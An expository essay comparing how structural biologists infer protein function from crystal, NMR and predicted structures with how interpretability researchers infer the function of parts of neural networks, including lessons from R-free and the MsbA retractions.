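# Inferring function from structure in proteins and in neural networks

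## What structure and function mean in a protein and in a neural network

Inferring function from structure means working out what something does from how its parts fit together. Structural biologists do this with proteins, the molecules that carry out most of the chemistry in a living cell. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a young branch of AI research, attempt it with artificial neural networks. They examine the numbers inside a trained network and try to establish what each part contributes to the output. Because proteins evolved and networks are produced by an automatic training procedure, neither has a designer who can explain what the parts do, so researchers have to work backwards from the finished object.

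How far the biologists' methods carry over depends on whether the two fields mean comparable things by "structure" and "function". Partly they do.

### Proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues. Cells use twenty standard kinds, so a protein can be written as a string of letters, its sequence, often a few hundred letters long. The chain collapses into a compact three-dimensional shape, the fold, which brings residues that are far apart in the sequence into contact.

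Many proteins are enzymes, catalysts that speed up chemical reactions and come out unchanged. The reaction takes place in a small region called the active site, typically a pocket where a few residues hold the reacting molecule in place and help particular bonds break or form. Much of the rest of the chain matters because it keeps those residues in position.

For a biologist, a protein's structure mainly means where its atoms are. Most of that knowledge came from X-ray crystallography, which works because X-rays have wavelengths close to the distances between atoms. Stony Brook University's *X-ray crystallography and the Fourier transform* describes the three-dimensional structure as indispensable for interpreting a protein's function correctly. A lecturer on MIT OpenCourseWare tells biochemistry students that structure determines function, but cautions that each crystal structure is only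 one snapshot of the enzyme. A working protein moves through a range of shapes, called its conformational ensemble.

### Neural networks

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training repeatedly changes the weights slightly to bring the network's outputs closer to the training data. After training, the weights stay fixed. To turn an input into an output, the network also computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, which change with every input.

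The basic unit of the calculation is the neuron. In the simplest common version it computes

*a* = max(0, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

where the *x*'s are activations from the previous layer, the *w*'s are weights, *b* is one more number that training sets, and *a* is the neuron's own activation. A positive weight means that the earlier neuron pushes this one up, a negative weight that it pushes it down. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, an essay on an image classifier named InceptionV1, describe a neuron that responds to cars. Its weights favour windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom.

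Language models use the transformer design, which treats text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, the transformer keeps a running vector called the residual stream, and every layer reads from that vector and adds its output to it. Attention layers alternate with MLP layers. As Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, attention layers move information between token positions, while MLP layers use neurons to process the information at each position. Because all layers add to the same vector, a late neuron can respond directly to the output of a very early one, so neurons are effectively more densely connected than a diagram of stacked layers suggests.

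"Structure" has a looser meaning for neural networks than in biology. Most often it means the architecture plus the weights. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) uses a definition that physicists and cell biologists share, in which one finds structure by exposing a system to many stimuli, recording many responses, and looking for parts that respond together. Biologists use this approach, called guilt by association, to find groups of cooperating genes, and the paper applies it to the components of a network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define structure more abstractly, as compressibility. On their definition, a system has structure to the extent that one can state the process behind it in fewer bits than the observations it generates, and a list of weights might contain very little.

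### Two senses of function

Haemoglobin carries oxygen and makes blood red, but most people would call only the first its function. Philosophers have offered two different reasons for this distinction.

On one account, which goes back to Robert Cummins in 1975, a part's function is the capacity that figures in an analysis of what some larger system can do. This causal-role function depends on which capacity of the larger system the analyst chooses to explain. Haemoglobin's function is to bind oxygen if the analyst is explaining how muscles get oxygen, but its colour also counts as a function if the analyst is explaining why people blush. *Function Ascription Practices in Circuit Interventions* (Mace, 2025) adopts a version of this account for neuroscience. The other account is historical, and defines a part's selected function as the effect for which evolution kept it. As far as anybody knows,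 this excludes haemoglobin's role in blushing, even though its colour explains the blush.

Both senses have a counterpart in networks. The causal-role function of a neuron or a group of weights is its contribution to something the network can do, such as telling dogs from cats. Its selected function would be the effect that led training to build and keep it, which is the way it lowered the error on the training data. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that some image classifiers identify fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Suppose that part of such a classifier responds to fingers. Training kept this part because it raised the score for "fish" on photographs of anglers holding their catch. When the classifier is given a photograph of a hand holding a cup, the part's causal role is to push the network towards a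 wrong answer, an effect that no training step favoured.

Evidence about selected function has to come from training, because the finished weights don't show why training kept them. Olah (2021), in the openly speculative note *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning*, pictures features as competing. If two circuits compute nearly the same thing, the better one gets most of the corrections and the other gets few, until training reuses its neurons. Researchers can also repeat training, which evolutionary biologists cannot do with the history of life. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models train, described to Quanta Magazine (2025) comparing many training runs that differ only in their random variation. If an internal structure and a behaviour are correlated across the runs, researchers can make a much stronger claim than they could by inspecting one finished model. But the correlation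 doesn't show whether training kept the structure for that behaviour or for something else that came with it.

Working biologists mostly use another distinction. The Gene Ontology, the standard vocabulary for labelling what genes and their products do, separates molecular function from biological process. A molecular function is a molecular-level activity, such as protein kinase activity, which means attaching phosphate groups to proteins. The label leaves out where, when and in what context the activity happens. A biological process, such as DNA repair, is a larger programme that requires many such activities. Part-of links connect functions to processes. For example, cyclin-dependent protein kinase activity is part of the regulation of the cell cycle. When a complex of several proteins performs an activity that no single member is responsible for, the vocabulary assigns the activity to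 the complex.

The induction head is a good example from neural networks. In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah describes it as a piece of an attention layer that searches the earlier text for a previous case like the present one, looks one step ahead from there, and copies what it finds. This matching and copying is the equivalent of a molecular function. The equivalent of a biological process would be in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt. The matching can be seen directly in the head's attention pattern. The evidence linking the head to in-context learning comes from the behavior of the whole model, including a visible bump in the training curve when the heads form, and Olah claims only "a non-trivial amount of evidence" for the link. Much confusion about what a part "does" arises when people demonstrate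 a narrow function, such as matching and copying, and then claim a broader one, such as in-context learning.

Just as some functions are assigned to a protein complex rather than to a single protein, a function in a neural network is often best assigned to a group of neurons. This is because networks often spread one feature (a property of the input that the network represents) over many neurons and use each neuron for several features, an arrangement known as superposition.

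### What a mechanistic explanation must contain

An explanation needs more than a list of parts and their functions. Philosophers of science who call themselves new mechanists have described what else it needs, and interpretability researchers have begun to cite them. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of interpretability research, uses William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen's definition of a mechanism as a structure that performs a function because of its component parts, their operations and their organisation.

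*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) gives a fuller list of what a mechanistic explanation needs: a phenomenon to explain, entities with properties such as location and shape, activities through which the entities bring about change, an organisation that shows how one stage affects the next, and conditions under which the mechanism starts and stops. To find a mechanism, scientists break the system into parts and its task into subtasks (decomposition), then match subtasks to parts (localisation). Localisation commits them to the claim that something in the system actually performs each subtask. They stop decomposing when they reach components that their discipline regards as unproblematic.

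Rabiza then fills in the list for an image classifier. The entities are neurons, filters and layers, the activities are arithmetical operations, and the process starts with an image and ends with a score for each label. This description fits every classifier of the same design, even an untrained one, so it does not explain why a particular network labels a particular picture a dog. A biochemist could fill in the list just as uninformatively by saying that atoms attract and repel each other and the product drifts away. Filling in the list is therefore necessary but not enough. The entities must also be chosen at the right level of detail. Biochemists can stop at residues and bonds because they already know from other work how these behave, but interpreters who stop at neurons explain almost nothing, even though they understand each neuron's arithmetic.

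Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that there is a single right level of description. Biologists study ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules, and none of these levels is the truly mechanistic one. They also warn against trying to understand internal structure apart from behaviour, since a part's role is its contribution to what the whole does. They point out that researchers use "feature" both for a pattern inside the network and for the thing in the world that the pattern represents, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the pattern the vehicle and the thing represented the content. This distinction has no obvious parallel in enzymes, because one can explain how an active site fits its target molecule without claiming that the site represents the molecule. Interpreters usually do claim that a part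 of a network represents something, and they need extra evidence to support that claim.

### How interpretability researchers have used biology

The comparison with structural biology has a short and rather thin history. *Zoom In* opens with examples of new instruments that let scientists see in finer detail and led to new fields. Microscopes revealed cells, and x-ray crystallography and other techniques revealed DNA, which led to the molecular revolution. The passage uses crystallography only to show that new instruments change what scientists study, and doesn't explain how to infer function from structure. Proteins appear later in the essay, in a thought experiment about whether anyone would still study cells in general if every species had cells with completely different organelles and proteins. Olah and colleagues raise it because they suspect, on evidence they call anecdotal, that similar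 features and circuits form in different networks.

*AI as Biology's Digital Microscope* comes a little closer, but it too gives a history of instruments. It places interpretability tools in a line with Antonie van Leeuwenhoek's lenses of 1674, Rosalind Franklin's X-ray data on DNA and John Kendrew's protein structure of 1958.

Interpretability researchers also borrow from other parts of biology, usually neuroscience. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) reports that leading figures have described their field as the neuroscience of artificial neural networks. In November 2026, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* found that the field still lacked a general logic for getting from interpretability results to claims about mechanisms, and it too drew on neuroscience. Lindsey and colleagues compare features to cells but warn readers not to take this literally, because cells are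 well defined and features so far are not. Olah's 2021 note tries several analogies that cannot all hold at once: weights as DNA, weights as an organism's body, and neurons as genes.

*Interpretability through two lenses*, a post from August 2025, argues that the biological style of interpretability adds complexity, because researchers train extra networks that yield millions of features and then have to interpret those features. The post recommends looking instead for a few aggregate quantities, as physicists did with pressure and temperature. A commenter replied that a one-line rhyme can make a model misbehave, and that an average over millions of parameters would miss that kind of failure. The reply seems right for anyone who wants to know what a particular part does.

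### Three ways to line the objects up

None of these works matches a network to a protein piece by piece. There are at least three ways to do so, and they differ in what they imply interpreters already have. These are proposals, and should be judged by whether they clarify anything.

Suppose a network's weights correspond to a protein's amino acid sequence. Under ordinary conditions, the sequence largely determines how the protein folds and therefore what it can do, yet nobody can find a binding pocket by reading three hundred letters. Weights likewise determine everything a network computes, but they look like noise. On this mapping, interpretability researchers have the sequence but lack the fold, an intermediate description in which the parts that work together appear side by side. Olah's talk gives a computing version of the same idea, comparing the weights to a compiled program whose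 source code nobody ever wrote, and the activations to the program's state while it runs.

Crystallographers measured protein folds one at a time for decades, and AlphaFold 2, an AI system that learned from those measurements, has since predicted structures for over 200 million proteins, according to *Structural Interpretations of Protein Language Model Representations via Differentiable Graph Partitioning* (2026). Researchers understand the workings of only a few neural networks, so a comparable predictor for networks would have little to learn from. The same paper reports that features from ESM-2, a model of protein sequences, were nearly sufficient by themselves for sorting enzymes into classes, but that adding a map of which residues touch in the folded protein helped a lot in finding the residues where other molecules bind. If networks are similar, statistics over a model's weights might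 show roughly what it is good at without showing where in the model the computation happens.

One weakness in the mapping is that a protein chain physically folds into a shape that exists whether or not anyone finds it, while a network's weights never turn into anything else. The network's "fold" would be a redescription of the same numbers, and there could be several good ones.

Atomic coordinates are the other natural match for the weights. A structure file lists where every atom sits, and a weight file lists how strongly every part acts on every other, with no measurement error. If weights are like coordinates, interpreters have the equivalent of a finished structure, more exact than any crystallographer has had, yet they learn much less from it than a biochemist would. A biochemist already knows how each of the twenty kinds of residue tends to behave, from chemistry done outside the protein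 in question. Interpreters have no comparable knowledge of neurons. Olah remarks in the talk that weights are hard to interpret in isolation and start to make sense once they connect features somebody already understands. For example, a dog-head detector excites a detector for heads with necks, on the side where the head belongs. Sharkey and colleagues add that neurons, attention heads and layers are poor units to begin with.

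A third possibility, compatible with either reading of the weights, is that activations may correspond to the shapes a protein takes up. The weights determine which patterns of activation can occur, and the input selects one of them. Recording the activations for a single prompt gives one snapshot, much as a single crystal does for a crystallographer, so a claim about function needs many inputs behind it. But a protein moves among its shapes by itself, and physics determines what share of the time it spends in each. A network runs only when someone supplies an input, so how often each pattern occurs depends on who is using the network and for what. Someone therefore has to choose a collection of inputs before an interpreter can describe the network's typical states.

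Comparing a network's weights to a protein's coordinates is more literal, because a weight defines which part of the network acts on which, but comparing them to a protein's sequence gives a better idea of what it is like to look at them.

### Computing a function and describing it

Under any of these mappings, the two fields still differ in that an interpreter can run the network, while a biologist cannot simply run a protein structure, even a perfect one. Someone has to discover, usually in the lab, which molecule an enzyme acts on, how fast, and what this does for the cell. Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress how strange it is that interpretability researchers have so much access to a system they still do not understand. They know the weights and architecture exactly, and can compute the output for any input, repeat every experiment perfectly, and intervene on any value in the network at any point.

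We can compute a network's output for any single prompt, but that doesn't tell us what its outputs have in common. Part of the difficulty is the number of possible prompts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token prompts, too many to ever tabulate their outputs. Inferring a network's function therefore means finding a description of it that is both true and short enough to understand.

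An explanation of a neural network can be short, or predict the model's outputs correctly, and still be inadequate. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a zip file is shorter than the original but doesn't help anyone understand the contents. They also distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation gives the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, where its intermediate steps also match the model's activations layer by layer. For example, a person might do modular addition, the kind used for hours on a clock, by ordinary carrying. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that did it with a Fourier transform, which turns the numbers into waves. Saying that the transformer adds and carries would have predicted its answers but misdescribed its steps.

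The contrast with proteins is less clear for a single part. A neuron's formula gives its activity exactly, which is the equivalent of a molecular function, but the formula is nearly useless to a reader who doesn't know what the *x*'s in it mean. The neuron's causal role depends on which capacity of the network someone wants to explain. Its selected function depends on the training history, and running the finished model can't establish it for certain.

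Exact access to a neural network removes one of the problems Mace describes in neuroscience and reduces another. Neuroscientists cannot hold the rest of a brain circuit constant while they alter one piece, and too many functions fit the same result. In one set of experiments, researchers marked the cells in a mouse's dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus, that were active in one setting, then reactivated them while the mouse received shocks in another. Back in the first setting, where nothing bad had happened, the mouse froze. According to Mace, at least six functions fit that result, and two of them exclude each other, namely storing the memory and keeping an index to a memory stored elsewhere. An interpreter of a neural network can solve the first problem by changing one number and freezing all the others. Experiments are also easier to run, which reduces the surplus of candidate functions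 but does not eliminate it. Someone who changes one component and finds that the model no longer produces a fact still has to determine whether the component stored the fact or pointed to it.

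## Obtaining a structure and knowing how far to trust it

Interpretability researchers start with a complete copy of the network they want to understand. Structural biologists must first work out a protein's structure by fitting a model to indirect measurements. Before inferring the protein's function from that structure, a biologist therefore needs to know which parts of it came from the data and which from assumptions.

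How far to trust a protein structure depends on the technique used to obtain it. In the blog post *AlphaFold Has a Data Problem*, crystallography researcher Wych estimates that X-ray crystallography produced about 82.5% of the structures in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive. Another 11% came from cryo-electron microscopy, which combines many noisy images of frozen molecules, and about 5% from nuclear magnetic resonance.

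### From X-ray spots to a map of electrons

Crystallographers first get a protein to form a crystal, in which the same arrangement of molecules repeats in three directions. The smallest repeating block is the unit cell. When an X-ray beam passes through the crystal, the scattered waves cancel out in most directions and reinforce each other in a few, so the detector records separate spots, called reflections.

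Each spot carries a label of three whole numbers, *h*, *k* and *l*, and corresponds to one wave of electron density running through the unit cell. The three numbers give how many times the wave repeats along each edge of the cell. Low numbers belong to broad waves that outline the molecule, and high numbers to fine waves that carry detail. The square root of a spot's brightness gives the wave's amplitude, |*F*|. Adding up all the waves gives the electron density ρ, which is how thickly electrons are packed at each point:

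ρ(*x*, *y*, *z*) = (1/*V*) Σ |*F*(*h*,*k*,*l*)| cos 2π(*hx* + *ky* + *lz* − φ(*h*,*k*,*l*))

Here *V* is the volume of the unit cell, and *x*, *y* and *z* are positions along its edges, as fractions of each edge's length. The phase, φ, is measured in fractions of a full turn and determines where the wave's crests fall. *CrysFormer*, a paper on solving structures with deep learning, writes the same Fourier sum with complex numbers.

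The detector records brightness but does not record the phase φ. A one-dimensional example shows how much this matters. Suppose a crystal has only two waves of equal strength, cos 2π*x* and cos 2π(2*x* − φ). If φ is 0, the crests coincide at *x* = 0 and the density has one tall peak there. If φ is ½, that peak vanishes and two lower ones appear, at about *x* = 0.21 and *x* = 0.79. Both crystals would produce identical spots, but a crystallographer would place one atom in the first and two in the second. *Introduction to phasing* (Taylor, 2010) reproduces a well-known picture of the same effect. It combines the amplitudes from an image of a duck with the phases from an image of a cat, and the result looks like a cat.

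As Taylor explains, the amplitudes and phases are connected only through the structure itself, so every method of recovering the phases relies on some prior knowledge of the structure. Max Perutz and John Kendrew soaked their protein crystals in solutions of heavy atoms. Adding one mercury atom to a protein of 1,000 atoms changes the brightness of the spots by about 25% on average, which is enough to locate the mercury. Its position narrows each unknown phase to two candidates, and crystallographers can use a second kind of heavy atom to choose between them. They can also take starting phases from a known structure that resembles the new one, usually a protein with more than a quarter of its sequence in common. They now often use AlphaFold predictions for this purpose, and *AlphaFold two years on* reports that these have worked in cases where every structure from the archive had failed.

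Once the phases are known, the crystallographer computes the map and fits atoms into it. How much guesswork this takes depends on the resolution, which is the size of the finest detail recorded in the spots. Resolution is measured in ångströms (1 Å is a ten-billionth of a metre, and two bonded carbon atoms sit about 1.5 Å apart). According to RCSB PDB's *Guide to Understanding PDB Data*, every atom is easy to see at 1 Å. At 3 Å or worse, the map shows only the basic contours of the chain, and the researcher has to infer where the atoms are from what chemists know about residues.

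### How a wrong structure gives itself away

To check a model, crystallographers calculate the spots it would produce and compare them with the measured ones. The R-factor is the total mismatch as a share of the total measured amplitude:

*R* = Σ | |*F*obs| − |*F*calc| | / Σ |*F*obs|

Suppose three spots have measured amplitudes of 100, 60 and 40, and the model gives 80, 70 and 30. The differences add up to 40 and the measured amplitudes to 200, so *R* is 0.20. RCSB PDB gives 0.20 as a typical value for a protein. *R* would be about 0.63 for a random scatter of atoms and 0 for a perfect model.

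But *R* can be low even when the model is wrong, because crystallographers adjust the model to fit the data, and a model with enough adjustable numbers can fit almost any data. Axel Brunger's *Free R value* (1992) proposed setting aside some of the spots, typically 10%, and never using them in the fitting. R-free is the same formula applied to those spots alone. If two held-out spots measure 70 and 30 and the model gives 50 and 36, R-free is 26/100, or 0.26, again a typical value. A large gap between *R* and R-free suggests that the model is fitting noise.

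In *Cross validation*, Brunger, Adams and Rice (2006) repeatedly refitted a model of the enzyme penicillopepsin, discarding more of the fine-detail data each time. The model got steadily worse, but its ordinary R-factor improved. Error estimates based on the held-out spots rose with the true error.

R-free can fail too, most famously for MsbA and EmrE, two proteins that carry molecules across bacterial membranes. Jeffrey (2009), in *Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA*, traces the failure to a home-made program that swapped pairs of measurements. The swap reversed the sign of the small differences used to find the phases, which produced a mirror image of the real map. With sharper data somebody would have noticed, because only mirror-image amino acids fit a mirror-image map. But the first MsbA data reached only 4.5 Å, and at that resolution it is very hard to see which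 way a helix twists. The researchers therefore built a normal protein into the reversed map and put essentially every atom in the wrong place.

The first model had an R-free of 45%, which should have been a warning. The team attributed this to disorder in the crystal and replaced the single model with 16 overlapping copies, which lowered R-free to 38%. The crystal also contained several near-identical copies of the protein, so the test spots, which the team had picked at random, were not really independent of the others. For a later MsbA structure, from *Salmonella*, the wrong model had an R-free of 33% and the corrected one 36%. The team published five papers containing the errors over four years, and retracted all five after work by other groups exposed them. Jeffrey thinks the researchers concentrated on getting R-free into the publishable range when they should have looked at how the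 model fitted the map.

Even an unbiased R-free is an average over the whole structure. Tickle (2012), in *Statistical quality indicators for electron-density maps*, points out that such global figures do not locate local errors. A claim about an active site depends on whether the map supports those few residues.

Correct crystallographic models also fit the diffraction data surprisingly badly. *Experience with exchange and archiving of raw data* reports typical R-factors of 20–25% for proteins, against measurement errors of around 5%, and *The Untangle Challenge for accurate ensemble models* also puts the misfit at about four times the experimental error. Much of the gap seems to come from using one set of coordinates to describe many moving, slightly different molecules.

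The crystal itself introduces errors that don't show up in any R-factor, because a model can fit the crystal perfectly and still misrepresent the protein in a cell. Neighbouring molecules press on each other at crystal contacts and can hold a flexible part in one position. Crystallographers also usually cool the crystal to about 100 K (−173 °C) to slow X-ray damage, and Wych stresses that protein shape, the surrounding water and drug binding can all change between that temperature and room temperature.

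### Distances from magnetic resonance

Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) needs no crystal. The protein, usually dissolved in water, sits in a strong magnet, where nuclei such as those of hydrogen absorb radio waves at particular frequencies. Nearby electrons shield each nucleus slightly, so its frequency depends on its surroundings. The chemical shift is the difference between this frequency and a reference frequency, in parts per million. In a magnet where hydrogen absorbs at 600 million cycles per second, a shift of 8 parts per million means a difference of 4,800 cycles per second. Researchers then have to work out which peak in the spectrum belongs to which atom.

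Shifts alone provide little information about the overall fold. Most of that information comes from pairs of hydrogen nuclei that are close together in space, even if they are far apart along the chain, because such nuclei transfer magnetisation to each other. The effect falls with the sixth power of the distance, so doubling the distance weakens it 64-fold, and beyond 5 or 6 Å it is usually too weak to detect. A detectable signal therefore gives a rough distance restraint, such as that two hydrogens lie within 5 Å of each other.

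A computer then searches for shapes of the chain that satisfy all the restraints together with the known lengths and angles of chemical bonds. Because the restraints are loose, many slightly different shapes satisfy them. Researchers therefore run the search repeatedly from different starting shapes and publish a bundle of the best results, often about twenty. The models in the bundle coincide where the restraints determine the chain's shape closely. If they differ in some region, the protein may be moving there or the researchers may have too few restraints, and they can't tell which from the bundle alone.

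If researchers match a peak to the wrong atom, the search pulls together two parts of the protein that never touch. They can often detect the mistake because no shape satisfies all the restraints. In a region with few other restraints, the mistake may go undetected, and all twenty models can contain the same error.

Size is the other limitation. The MIT OpenCourseWare lecturer explains that more residues produce more peaks, until they overlap too much to tell apart. Large molecules also tumble slowly in solution, so their signals fade before the instrument can detect them. Spectroscopy's *Lewis Kay on NMR's Expanding Role in the Post–AlphaFold Era* (2025) describes how Kay's group overcame this by replacing most of the hydrogen with a heavier isotope and tracking only a few chemical groups. They can now study assemblies approaching a megadalton, or roughly 9,000 residues, though mostly to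 learn how known structures move.

### Calculating the motion

Molecular dynamics measures nothing. It is a calculation that starts from a structure, usually an experimental one, and works out how the atoms would move. Its core is the force field, a formula for the energy of any arrangement of the atoms. A typical one looks like this:

*E* = Σ *k*(*b* − *b*₀)² + Σ *k*′(θ − θ₀)² + Σ *k*″[1 + cos(*n*ω − δ)] + Σ (*A*/*r*¹² − *B*/*r*⁶ + *Cq*₁*q*₂/*r*)

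The first two terms treat bond lengths *b* and bond angles θ as springs with a preferred value. The third covers the twisting ω of the chain around a bond. The last covers pairs of atoms at a distance *r*, which repel each other when they get too close, attract weakly when slightly further apart, and also attract or repel according to their charges *q*. The other letters are constants fitted to laboratory measurements and quantum calculations.

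The slope of the energy gives the force on each atom, and Newton's second law turns the force into an acceleration. The program moves every atom a tiny distance, recalculates the forces and repeats. Each step has to be much shorter than the fastest vibration in the molecule, which takes about 10 femtoseconds (a femtosecond is 10⁻¹⁵ seconds), so a common choice is 2 femtoseconds. Many interesting changes in proteins take around a millisecond, which requires 10⁻³ / (2 × 10⁻¹⁵) = 5 × 10¹¹ steps. At a thousand steps per second, a computer would need about 16 years. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (2021) put the limit for folding a protein from scratch this way at 10 to 80 residues.

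Small errors in the force field can have large effects, because the share of time a protein spends in a shape depends exponentially on that shape's energy. At room temperature, an error of one kilocalorie per mole in the energy difference between two shapes, which is less than the strength of a typical hydrogen bond, changes their predicted ratio about fivefold. Researchers can't detect such an error from a single simulation. Repeating the simulation can show that the runs were too short, if their results disagree, but even matching results may be wrong because every run used the same bad constants. To find the error, researchers have to compare the results with an experiment, or at least with a different force field.

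### Predicted structures as hypotheses

AlphaFold predicts a protein's structure from its sequence and related sequences. It gives each residue a confidence score from 0 to 100, which estimates how accurate the prediction is at that residue.

*AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023) compared AlphaFold 2 predictions with 102 good electron density maps. It used maps computed without any information from the published models, because a mismatch between a prediction and a published model would not show which was wrong. The average correlation with the maps was 0.86 for the published models and 0.56 for the predictions. Bending each prediction smoothly towards the published model, to remove overall distortion, raised the predictions' average only to 0.67.

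They also measured how far each residue's central carbon atom lay from its position in the published model. As a baseline, they used pairs of structures of the same protein in differently packed crystals.

| AlphaFold's confidence | Median error | Share off by more than 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| *Same protein, two crystals* | *0.3 Å* | *5%* |

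The score is informative, but one in ten of the most confident positions is badly off. AlphaFold's errors are about twice as large as the differences between crystals of the same protein, which suggests that protein flexibility alone doesn't explain them. Terwilliger and colleagues accept that in particular spots the prediction may show another genuine shape.

For inferring function, the results on side chains are more worrying. Side chains are the parts that differ between kinds of residue, and they do much of the chemistry in an active site. Among residues with a confidence of at least 70, about 20% of the predicted side chains differed from the published model, and 7% of the total clearly contradicted the map. For pairs of crystals, the figures were 6% and 2%. Terwilliger and colleagues also checked 733 residues that the original papers had singled out for discussion, and again 7% contradicted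 the map. Important residues were no easier to predict in this sample, even though evolution tightly constrains them.

An error of 1 Å hardly affects a comparison of two distantly related folds, but it can ruin a prediction of how a drug fits into a pocket. The test proteins were relatively easy for AlphaFold: 86% of their residues scored above 90, compared with 36% across all human proteins. Many of the low-scoring human regions probably have no fixed shape to predict.

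AlphaFold 2 also left out bound molecules, chemical modifications and the protein's environment. It was trained on the archive, which consists mostly of crystal structures, so *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* argues that it predicts a protein's shape under conditions in which the protein is likely to crystallise. Wych adds that it was trained on models that fit the experimental measurements imperfectly, not on the measurements themselves.

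AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts the structures of complexes of proteins with DNA, RNA and potential drugs. EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* now holds over 260 million predictions. In May 2026, the research institute Biohub released an atlas of 1.1 billion, made with ESMFold2, a model that outperforms AlphaFold 3 on complexes of interacting proteins. The biologist Martin Steinegger asks how well ESMFold2 does on proteins unlike any already known, which was a weakness of the first ESMFold (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026, *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*).

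John Moult, who co-founded the field's main prediction contest, was not surprised when Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team in 2026, since the team had done what it set out to do. But he told Randolph, in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, that a "whole string" of related problems remains. Researchers still struggle to predict how proteins switch between shapes and how other molecules bind to them, and inferring a function often requires this information. The advice to treat a prediction as a hypothesis still seems right, even if today's predictions are better than those of 2023.

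### What the owner of a network has

A network's owner can read every weight and activation exactly, and so faces none of these problems. A program can pause the calculation after any layer, copy the activations and continue without changing the result, whereas X-rays damage the crystal they measure. The copy includes every value, while a diffraction experiment doesn't record the phases. The network also doesn't have to be frozen or packed into a crystal, as proteins often are.

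Recording a neural network's activations also takes little time. A transformer with 50 layers and a residual stream of 5,000 numbers produces 50 × 5,000 = 250,000 residual-stream values per token, so a 1,000-token prompt yields 250 million, not counting the neurons inside the layers. A researcher can record them all in seconds and repeat the recording later, whereas crystallising a single new protein can take months and may fail.

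Two runs of a model on the same prompt can differ in the last digits of their results, because computers round numbers and many processors may add them in a varying order. Occasionally this changes which of two nearly tied words the model produces next. Researchers can prevent it by fixing the order of the additions. A bigger limitation is that only those who hold the weights have complete access to the model. Someone who can only send prompts to a company's model sees little beyond its outputs.

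Once the measurements are complete, the remaining difficulty is interpreting them. Crystallographers know that a clear electron density map of a protein must contain a chain of familiar amino acids, in an order they can usually read from the gene. Researchers interpreting neural networks have no such list of parts to look for.

An R-factor for explanations of networks could compare the activations that an explanation implies with the real ones. A copy of the network would score a perfect 0 on every input, including held-out inputs, but would explain nothing. In crystallography, a good fit is hard to get, so it counts as evidence that the model is right. An interpreter can start with a perfect fit, and usually has to give some of it up to get a description that a person can follow. More measurement won't settle how much to give up, or what to keep. Protein crystallography has a milder form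 of this problem. Its R-factors stay high because the data are more accurate than the models people know how to write down.

### Where measurement error comes back

Interpreters often study a simpler stand-in for the network. One common choice is a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. The stand-in always leaves some reconstruction error, much as a crystallographer's fitted model never matches the data perfectly.

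The case for R-free applies directly here, so interpreters should score the stand-in on text that wasn't used to fit it. They should choose that text carefully, because test data can be too closely related to the fitted data. The MsbA team's test spots had this problem, and so do random words held out from documents whose other words were used for fitting. Holding out whole documents is safer. Interpreters also have the advantage that they can run the network on new text whenever they like, while a crystallographer has only the spots from the crystal.

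A better fit can also mislead, as it did with the sixteen copies of MsbA. A larger dictionary usually reproduces the activations more closely, but this doesn't show that its entries correspond to anything the network uses. Tickle's warning about averages matters at least as much for networks as for proteins. A stand-in that does well over millions of ordinary sentences may do badly on the few unusual prompts that someone wants to explain, so the error on those prompts is the one to report.

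Someone who reads the original weights and activations does not need these precautions, because they are not relying on a fitted model that could be wrong. They can still misdescribe what they read, and they can still make the kind of mistake that started the MsbA affair, which was a bug in a program that relabelled good data. For example, a script that reads the wrong layer, or is off by one token, will return exact numbers for the wrong part of the network.

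## Choosing the parts to which a function can be given

Researchers must divide a neural network into parts before they can say what each part does, and a bad division can make a simple mechanism seem impossible to understand. Biologists seldom face this problem because proteins are already divided into parts.

### Parts that chemistry and evolution supply

A cell builds a protein by joining residues one at a time, so chemistry determines where one residue ends and the next begins. Each type of residue also keeps its chemical properties from one protein to the next. For example, lysine usually carries a positive charge, and leucine is hydrophobic.

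The domain is another natural part, between the residue and the whole chain in size. It is a stretch of perhaps 50 to 250 residues that folds into a compact shape by itself. Biochemists can look for domains by briefly treating a protein with an enzyme that cuts protein chains, because the enzyme cuts the loose linkers between domains much faster than the domains themselves. They can also have bacteria make a suspected domain on its own, then check whether it still folds and binds its usual partner.

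Evolution provides separate evidence for treating domains as parts with their own functions. Cells sometimes duplicate a segment of DNA or insert it into another gene, so the same domain occurs in many proteins, next to different domains. The SH2 domain, which is about 100 residues long and found in about 110 human proteins, binds a tyrosine residue that carries a phosphate group. In the enzyme Src, it sits next to a domain that attaches phosphates to other proteins. Grb2 also contains an SH2 domain but has no phosphate-attaching domain, and only links other proteins together.

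Test-tube experiments and genome comparisons mostly pick out the same stretches of chain, though they could easily have picked out different ones. This agreement is a good reason to think that domains are real units. However, in pyruvate kinase one domain interrupts another, so the outer domain consists of two separate stretches of chain. Many active sites also lie in the cleft between two domains, and neither domain can do the chemistry alone.

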